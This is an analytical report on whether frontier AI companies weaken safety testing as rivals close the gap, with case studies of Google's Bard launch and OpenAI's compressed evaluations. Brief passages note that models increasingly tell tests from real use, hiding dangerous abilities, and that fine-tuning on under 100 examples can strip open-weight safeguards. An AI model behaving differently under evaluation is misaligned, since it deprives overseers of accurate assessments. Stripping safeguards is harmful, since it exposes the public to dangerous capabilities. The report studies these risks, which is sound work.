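# Do leading AI companies become less careful as competitors catch up?

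## What it means for a leader to become less careful

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have promised governments and the public that they will test new models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. Keeping these promises takes time and money, which are harder to justify inside a company when a competitor is about to sell something just as good. Whether the leading companies become less careful as others catch up is mainly a question about their conduct, but the answer also matters to anyone whose work helps the others catch up.

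Suppose a university group publishes a cheaper way to train models to reason. The company with the best model already knew the method, but a competitor some months behind did not, and it uses the paper to partly catch up. The leading company's managers now expect a rival product sooner, so they cut short the long round of safety tests they had planned before their next release. Their model reaches the public with a flaw that the missing weeks of testing might have caught. Any harm comes from this model, though nobody has misused the published method and the competitor's model may be harmless.

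The company in front in this example is a frontier leader, a developer whose best model is at or near the top in capability at a given time. Several companies can be frontier leaders at once. A follower is a developer whose best model trails the leader's, and the capability gap is how far it trails, usually given in months. Follower uplift is anything that speeds a follower's progress, which can include a published method or the release of a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its output.

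The shortened testing is an indirect effect of follower uplift. Its size depends on pass-through, the share of each lost month of lead that the leader takes out of its safety work. If leaders absorb all of the loss elsewhere, for instance by cutting features or accepting lower sales, pass-through is zero and there is no indirect effect.

The direct effect is the risk from the follower's own, now stronger, model, which exists whether or not the leader reacts. Most of the evidence for it concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original developer has no control over what people then do with such a model. Developers have tried to make dangerous knowledge hard to restore, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can undo some of these protections. The nonprofit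 SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind leading American models on cybersecurity and biology. The model refused none of the hazardous tasks in the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline experiment in which its successor, GLM-5.3, built working attacks on a popular web browser.

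The direct effect can contribute to the indirect one through marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. Once a follower has made a dangerous ability widely available, a leader can argue that its own precautions against that ability prevent little harm. This argument has some merit, but it is weakest for the newest abilities, since a leader's latest model can usually do things that no follower's model can. It also doesn't apply to accidents with the leader's own systems, since a rival's bad behavior doesn't make those less likely. Some companies' policies nonetheless include competitor-contingent clauses, which make their safety requirements depend on what rivals do or how close they are.

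### Signs of caution

These policies are safety frameworks, in which a company publishes how it will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. Before a release, the company tests the model, compares the results with the thresholds and decides which safeguards the model needs. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering and monitoring its use, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights from theft. The company then describes the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, also called a model card, which outsiders expect on the day of release.

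Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards under this procedure, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. By the end of that year, at least 12 companies had safety frameworks.

In this report, a developer's caution is the speed, money or capability it gives up to reduce the risk of harm. This sacrifice can be large. A model that writes excellent code, for example, is worth a lot to paying customers, but much of the same skill also helps attackers. Outsiders can't measure the full sacrifice, so they have to rely on four kinds of evidence: written commitments, the time and resources that go into testing, delays or restrictions on release, and timely disclosure.

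Written commitments are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare an old version of a framework with a new one. But the comparison shows only changes in wording. A company can keep a rule and ignore it, or delete a rule that never worked and continue testing as rigorously as before. Some commitments are also so vague that almost nothing a company does would break them.

Testing time is a more direct measure of how careful a company is, but companies rarely publish it, so the public often depends on what individual testers tell journalists. Shorter testing doesn't necessarily mean weaker testing, because automated tools may have replaced slow manual work, or the new model may be a small update of one the company already knows well. Long tests can also miss a great deal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish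 a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. And if each model is more dangerous than the last, a company that keeps testing time the same is taking bigger risks.

A company loses revenue when it delays or restricts a release, so doing this is fairly convincing evidence of caution if safety was the reason. It is often impossible to tell the reason from the dates alone. Google gave its model Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It could have used the time between for safety testing, customer trials, or finding enough chips to run the model. Restricting access also makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a leader's outputs, so a leader worried about its competitors has a commercial reason to restrict access too. Nor do release dates show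 how a company's own staff use a model before anyone else has it.

A company can also become less careful about disclosure. When it publishes a system card weeks after releasing a model, people begin using the model before outsiders can examine the evidence for its safety. The delay doesn't show that the company skipped the tests, since it may have completed them and only been late in writing them up. A report published on time may still describe thin testing.

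Each sign can mislead, so the case is stronger when several appear together, for example when testers report having less time, the system card is late and the framework has just become more permissive. Even then, the signs only show a change from the company's past conduct. Judging the effect of competition requires comparing the company's conduct with what it would have done if its rivals had been further behind, which nobody can observe directly.

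### How close the followers are

Two gaps are relevant to a leader's decisions. The first is among the top American companies, and the second is between those companies and the developers of open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

The ranking of the American companies changes within weeks. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first at 169 on October 23, 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) called the record notable in *The Epoch Brief* because it was above the existing trend.

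When the top models score close together, a few weeks of extra testing can decide which company has the best model on the market. In late October, Google's best model scored 50 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, eight points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 60 three weeks later. By then, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon, and only Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above Astra.

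Open-weight developers are further back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag on December 3, 2026, using a scale from Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over time. It counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

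These figures measure how long ago the leaders passed a certain point, not how long a follower will need to reach where the leaders are now. They also grow by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true gap is larger.

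For cybersecurity the gap looks wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. The top open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leaders had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months with its own tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). So a leader that appeals to marginal risk in cybersecurity can point to open models about as good as its own from half a year ago, but not to any that equal its newest.

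These numbers vary so much with the choice of test that it would be a mistake to rely heavily on any one of them. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with harder tests, most of them private, which widened the measured gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 3 points to 12. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One possible reason is that developers can prepare a model, deliberately or not, for public questions.

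The history of the gap depends just as much on how it is measured. The same analysis found the gap smallest in January 2025, around the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whereas by Raschka's count DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Meta's earlier Llama 3.1 405B only 71. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of about three months on its general index in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) puts it at four months for the period from January 2026. These figures don't show the Chinese developers steadily catching up. A leader's managers respond to the gap they believe exists, and they know their own unreleased models.

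### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Judging whether a company has become less careful requires a standard, and the companies themselves supplied two. One is the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted on July 21, 2023. They agreed to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and to public reports on their systems' capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights and to share information about risks with each other and with governments.

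The White House commitments set no minimum for testing and no deadline for the reports, which matters when judging whether a system card was late. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that, under an accompanying document, commitments that mention particular systems cover only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. Later flagship models easily exceed that threshold, but a weaker model from the same company may not. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

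The second set of promises goes much further. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and to explain how the company chose those thresholds. The companies also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training, and to give this work enough resources. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

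That last promise makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on regardless, but the text gives companies discretion elsewhere. Each company sets its own thresholds, which it may base on capabilities, safeguards or "other relevant risk factors", a phrase broad enough to include an argument about marginal risk. It may revise its approach as the science develops, as long as it says so publicly and gives its reasons, so rewriting a framework does not in itself break the Seoul commitments. A company may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

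The original signatories included one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, were not among them, so an American leader that keeps its commitments is competing partly against companies that never made them.

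## Google's release policy after ChatGPT

Google released its first public chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments, so there is no safety framework to compare the release with. The release is still unusually well documented, because journalists obtained internal documents and Google executives later had to explain their actions in court.

### Why LaMDA stayed private

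Bard grew out of Meena, a chatbot that the Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started as a side project. Google described Meena in a 2020 research paper, and the chatbot's developers wanted to release it, at least in a limited form. A former product manager told the Wall Street Journal that Google's leadership refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness (the Journal's March 2023 account appears in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*). A Google spokesman said only that the company had reviewed the chatbot many times and held it back for various reasons.

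De Freitas's team, which Noam Shazeer had joined, gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Shazeer had helped develop the Transformer, the model design used in both LaMDA and ChatGPT. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. The developers wanted to release a public demo and add LaMDA to Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Google experimented with Assistant but released nothing, and De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to start their own chatbot company.

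Google's own measurements gave it reason to wait. For *LaMDA* (2022), the company's researchers paid workers to rate the model's answers for quality, safety and groundedness. Groundedness is the percentage of answers supported by authoritative sources, counting only answers that make claims about the outside world. Making the model larger improved its conversation much more than its safety and groundedness. Further training on labeled examples and access to tools such as a search system improved both considerably, but the model still fell short of human performance on both.

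According to the Journal's sources, controversies such as the departures of Timnit Gebru and Blake Lemoine also made executives worry that a public demo could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, left in late 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. (She said Google fired her, which the company denied.) Google fired Lemoine, an engineer, in 2022 after he published conversations with LaMDA and claimed it was sentient.

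Google was nevertheless moving slowly toward a release before ChatGPT came out. By Lemoine's account, it considered launching a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but decided against it when his claims began causing controversy inside the company. That August, Google began letting small groups of people try LaMDA through guided demos, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*.

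### The response to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. At a staff meeting in early December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had already had its own conversational model, LaMDA, for a while. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving more conservatively, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2022). Billions of people used Google's search engine and needed to trust its answers, whereas ChatGPT had just passed one million users. Dean also said that the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout because the models made things up when they were unsure. But he wanted to get it into real products, and Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, said that the company had a lot planned for 2023.

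By then Pichai had already declared a "code red", an internal alarm that upended existing plans to speed up AI products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for strategy meetings at his invitation. The New York Times later obtained a recording in which Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, described a meeting of the executives who review new technology. According to Gennai, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, told them that releasing AI was the company's priority and that they should fast-track projects, and some replied that they would maintain safety standards. Communications Today republished the Times article about the recording as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

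In January 2023 the Times reported on a slide presentation that set out Google's plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. A fast-track process called the Green Lane would push the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical to approve projects more quickly, and development teams would get ways to conduct their own reviews. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products and a version of its search engine with chatbot features that year.

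The standards varied by product, according to the report as it appeared in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. Google prioritized accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation for the search chatbot. For other products, it set a lower bar and aimed to curb hateful, dangerous and misleading output rather than prevent it. Together with faster reviews and a lower bar, "recalibrate" can only mean accepting more risk, although the word alone could mean a change in either direction. This is strong evidence because it comes from Google's own planning slides, though the public knows them only from journalists' descriptions.

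Pichai announced Bard on February 6, 2023, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. At first only "trusted testers" could use it, and it ran on a smaller version of LaMDA that needed less computing power. Pichai promised that its answers would meet a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness. Microsoft had already invited journalists to an event on February 7, where it presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Bard then got a question about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in a public demonstration, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value, according to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*.

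On March 21, Google began letting people in the United States and Britain sign up to use Bard. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called Bard an early experiment and warned that it could present false information confidently. They also described safeguards, including a cap on conversation length. Google had kept Meena and LaMDA from the general public for about three years, and it released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

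### The internal review of Bard

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, covers the weeks before Bard's launch and drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said that its scuba diving advice would probably result in serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted an internal message begging the company not to launch Bard. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

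Google scored its products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release. At a meeting in December 2022, Gennai told the Responsible Innovation group that child safety would still require a score of 100 percent, but that 80 or 85 percent, rather than 99, might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Companies seldom put a number on how far they might lower a standard. Bloomberg did not report whether Google adopted Gennai's suggestion or how Bard scored.

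In March, two of Gennai's reviewers assessed Bard and recommended blocking its release. People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and downplayed the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai told the Times that the reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to go ahead, because Bard was an experiment, and that the edits corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed more risks. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't one person's alone, and that a group of senior leaders from product, research and business had received the analysis and approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

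Neither reply denies that the reviewers opposed the launch. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated outline, states that reviewers decide whether the company should pursue an application, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had no say. But the outline also states that every review is different, so Google may have had other rules for experiments.

Reviewers can be too cautious, so overruling them isn't necessarily reckless. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors, and Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority. The more serious allegation is that Gennai removed the recommendation, because the leaders who approved the launch may then never have read it. The published accounts don't establish whether they did.

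### The dispute over Google's motives

In the autumn of 2023, the US Justice Department took Google to trial over its dominance in search. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that the company had held back generative AI because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity". The Justice Department argued that Google was far ahead in the technology and had delayed it for fear of losing its search monopoly. As evidence, it pointed to how quickly Google moved once Microsoft entered the race (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*).

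Each side had an interest in its version, since Google was defending itself and the government needed to show that consumers had suffered. If the government is right that Google kept LaMDA private mainly to protect its search revenue, the delay was not much of a sacrifice for safety, and releasing Bard gave up less caution than it seems to. Concern for safety and concern for revenue are hard to separate, because a chatbot that invents facts endangers both its users and the reputation of a search engine. Dean's answer to employees in December also mixed the two.

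Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, rejected the government's contention that Google had rushed Bard out after Microsoft's announcement. She argued that Microsoft's presentation had also contained errors, and that Google had hesitated because the technology was new and made mistakes. Her argument doesn't explain why Google stopped hesitating when it did. In February, an employee working on AI at Google told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its projects and was "trying to respond super quickly".

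When Bard launched, it still had the main flaw that Dean had cited in December, which was inaccuracy. Pichai said in an interview quoted by Murray (2023) in April that Bard still made things up and that nobody in the field had solved this. Google told the Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, which may have made the decision to launch Bard easier.

Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT changed how Google expected the public to react to a flawed chatbot. ChatGPT's popularity showed that people would use a chatbot despite its mistakes, so Google may have come to expect less damage to its reputation from an occasional false answer. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the flaws of products labeled as experiments. Google said that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much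 excitement around the technology it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. A company could decide that mistakes would do less damage without feeling threatened by a competitor, but that decision alone would hardly explain Google's code red.

Google still released some products cautiously. In October 2023 it offered its AI-powered search in only three countries, to users who opted in, with a warning about its limitations.

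### Anthropic's unreleased model

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT and chose not to release it, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said on a podcast that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022 but held it back because it worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported in February 2026. Amodei said that once another company had released a chatbot, the race was on and Anthropic could release its own. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he estimates that the world probably gained "a few months" and says that the decision had a clear business cost.

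This is a chief executive's flattering account of a decision more than three years old, and outsiders can't check how good the 2022 model was or how much money Anthropic gave up. If it is accurate, Anthropic made a real sacrifice by letting another company be first in a huge new market. It also didn't abandon its principles by releasing Claude later, because it had waited to avoid starting a race and OpenAI had since started one. Google had said it was waiting for a different reason, which was that chatbots produced false and toxic answers. That was still true after ChatGPT, so Google set aside its stated reason when it released its own chatbot.

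### Leader or follower?

Whether Google counts as a frontier leader depends on whether it is judged by its research or its products. In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer was "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training AI models, according to an email quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Concern Over Google's Lead Drove OpenAI Investment*. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, has called Google's LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. But Google had no comparable product that the public could freely use, and by the time Bard opened, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. From the point of view of Google's managers, a smaller company had already overtaken them.

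In early 2023, Google was catching up as much as it was being caught, and its behavior fits the experimental finding that players who are behind take more risk. Microsoft, which had trailed Google in search for years, behaved similarly. Its executive Sam Schillace wrote to colleagues that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things they could fix later. In mid-March, Microsoft laid off what remained of one of its largest technology ethics teams, although it said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics. A leader that is still ahead and sees a rival closing in may react less strongly than either company did.

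Bard's risks were also milder than those that safety frameworks address. Google's reviewers worried about false, biased and harmful answers, not about help with biological weapons, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company treats severe risks. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, before it published the model's safety report, is more relevant.

Google had itself given OpenAI a good deal of follower uplift. It published the Transformer in 2017, OpenAI built ChatGPT on that design, and ChatGPT's success then led Google to accept more risk. This is a real example of the indirect effect of helping a follower. However, the process took more than five years and OpenAI contributed much work of its own, so it would be a stretch to blame the 2017 paper for the way Google launched Bard.

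## OpenAI's faster releases and shorter testing after DeepSeek-R1

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had introduced this type of model four months earlier, with a preview of o1. OpenAI was clearly a frontier leader when R1 came out, so its reaction is a better test of how leaders respond to followers than Google's reaction to ChatGPT.

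*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on the model, compares it with the December 2024 version of o1. On problems from the AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent and o1 scored 79.2. They were also nearly level in competitive programming, where R1 was rated 2029 and o1 2061. R1 trailed on graduate-level science questions (71.5 percent to 75.7) and did much worse on a test of factual knowledge (30.1 percent to 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the companies may have run the tests differently. But on January 24, R1 also tied for first place with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for writing style on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

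R1 threatened OpenAI's business more than these scores alone suggest. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use and modify the model, even commercially. It also charged much less than OpenAI for access, according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. Shares of several large technology companies fell sharply on news of the model's low training cost. The paper puts the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, excluding the base model, DeepSeek-V3.

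DeepSeek also described its training method in detail, which OpenAI had not done for o1, so R1 provided follower uplift to every other developer. R1 also posed a direct risk, since anyone could modify it and the paper rates its built-in safety as only moderate. Whether R1 also had an indirect effect depends on how OpenAI responded.

### OpenAI's releases in early 2025

On January 28, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 "an impressive model" and wrote, "we will pull up some releases". Three days later he told Reddit users that OpenAI would still produce better models but keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He also said OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, and the company released open-weight models, called gpt-oss, that August.

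It is rare for the head of a leading company to say publicly that a follower's progress will make it release models sooner. But pulling up a release means moving it ahead of an earlier plan, so a launch in the following weeks is evidence of acceleration only if OpenAI had meant to launch later. The main events were these:

- January 31: OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model that it had previewed in December, as OpenAI (2025) noted in the announcement. This launch was on schedule. On January 17, three days before R1 came out, Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) had reported that the model would arrive in a couple of weeks. In a post from the same day, quoted by Windows Central, Altman thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested it.
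- February 2: OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, before publishing a safety report for it. OpenAI had announced no launch date, so there is no public plan to compare this one with. The company could hardly have built such a product in the two weeks after R1, but it may have launched it earlier than intended.
- Mid-February: Altman announced that o3, the full-sized model, would not come out separately and would become part of GPT-5, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Delays GPT-5*. In January the plan had been to release o3 after o3-mini, so this was a delay.
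- April 4: Altman reversed the decision. OpenAI would release o3 and another model, o4-mini, in a couple of weeks, and GPT-5 a few months later.
- April 16: OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 followed on August 7.

Altman gave several reasons for the April reversal, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'*. He said that OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than expected, that combining everything in one model was harder than expected, and that the company needed enough computing capacity to meet demand. None of these reasons involves a competitor. However, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, and without o3 OpenAI would have had no new top reasoning model until the summer, so competition may well have been an unstated reason.

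The public record therefore doesn't show that R1 led OpenAI to release any particular product earlier. Deep research is the most likely case, while o3-mini came out when OpenAI had said it would, and o3 probably came out later than the company had expected in January. Altman's promise is good evidence of what he wanted customers and investors to believe after a bad week, but weaker evidence that OpenAI changed its schedule.

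### The Financial Times report on testing

A week after Altman's April announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. One person said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, Windows Central reported. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said of the newer, more powerful models, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

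Other complaints were about what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to checking whether someone could adapt its models for purposes such as making biological weapons. Testers do this by fine-tuning a model (training it further on specialized data) and then measuring how dangerous it is. OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes the Financial Times report. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models.

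OpenAI had also let testers evaluate checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. A former technical employee said relying on them was bad practice because the public gets a different model from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

The sources for these claims are anonymous, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, supports some of them. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR wrote that it evaluated o3 before its release "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. METR expected that more work would have produced higher scores. Two months earlier, it had received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before that model's release.

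Comparing six months with a few days still probably overstates the change. OpenAI began testing GPT-4 before ChatGPT existed, when it had no chatbot market to defend and little experience with a model that powerful. The Financial Times' figure describes how long particular people had with a model, and OpenAI could have tested o3 for months while giving some of them only a few days. It had said in December 2024, almost four months before the release, that it was testing o3. The sudden change of plans in April may also have contributed to the short testing times, since Altman announced o3's release only twelve days in advance.

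The sources blamed competition, telling the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Investing.com's article also lists Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek. If this is right, R1 was one of several pressures, and we can't tell from the testers' complaints how much of the lost time was due to it.

### What automated tests can replace

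OpenAI's main defense was that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also argued that no standard required fine-tuning tests and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. A spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The day before Obsolete published its article, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

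The argument about automation is a good one for some tests, because a company can run thousands of exam questions, harmful requests or programming tasks at once and have another model grade the answers.

Other tests depend on people, and more computers won't speed them up much. To learn whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit beginners and observe them with and without the model. Fine-tuning for dangerous uses requires data that experts must choose and check. Automated tests also measure only the dangers their designers thought to include. Experts who use a model for weeks may notice something unexpected, as seems to have happened with GPT-4, where some capabilities took two months to surface.

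Elicitation, the search for prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance, is partly automated. Software can run the attempts, but people usually have to study the failures and think of improvements. When METR evaluated a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, it spent about one workday on elicitation for each and warned that other scaffolds might work much better. Anyone could already download those models, so METR did not have to finish before a company's release date. Evaluators have limited staff, so a longer testing period helps only if people are available to do the work.

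Poor elicitation is a particular problem for safety frameworks because a hurried test is much more likely to understate what a model can do than to overstate it. OpenAI reports in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that its internal Safety Advisory Group judged both models to be below the "High" capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. That judgment may well have been correct. But a company that shortens its tests is more likely to conclude that a model doesn't need the stronger safeguards, and it also saves money by not adding them.

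OpenAI has not published which tests it automated or how long the others took, which makes its defense harder to assess. Automation probably explains part of the reduction in testing time, but it does not seem to address the complaints about fine-tuning and outside testers.

### GPT-4o, eight months before R1

OpenAI's testers had complained about lack of time well before DeepSeek became a serious competitor. The company announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the model's evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

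GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework it had adopted the previous year. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

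A member of the preparedness team gave a more favorable account, saying that one week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was sensible because it let the company keep its launch date without releasing a dangerous model. But it could only help if a problem showed up within the week, and the Safety Advisory Group still had little time to study the results.

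OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She said it had also committed to giving the process more time. The team member recalled that they had told each other, "Let's not do it again." Eleven months later, people told the Financial Times that they had only days to test o3.

The Post's article doesn't connect the launch date to Google's conference, so the timing is only circumstantial evidence that OpenAI was racing Google. More importantly, if OpenAI completed its main tests for catastrophic risks in one week in May 2024, then much of the decline in testing time since GPT-4 happened before R1 came out, and R1 can't have started the trend. R1 may still have made it harder for OpenAI to keep its promise of more time for testing.

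### The "code red" after Gemini 3

In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's best model on several tests. On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees, three years after Google declared one in response to ChatGPT. He wrote that OpenAI would put more resources into improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its advertising plans, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Altman also promised to release a new reasoning model the following week, which he said had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

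OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, only 29 days after GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had come 97 days after GPT-5, according to the dates in 9to5Mac, which cited reports that the code red would bring the next upgrade sooner than expected. TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says some employees reportedly asked the company to postpone the release so they could improve the model.

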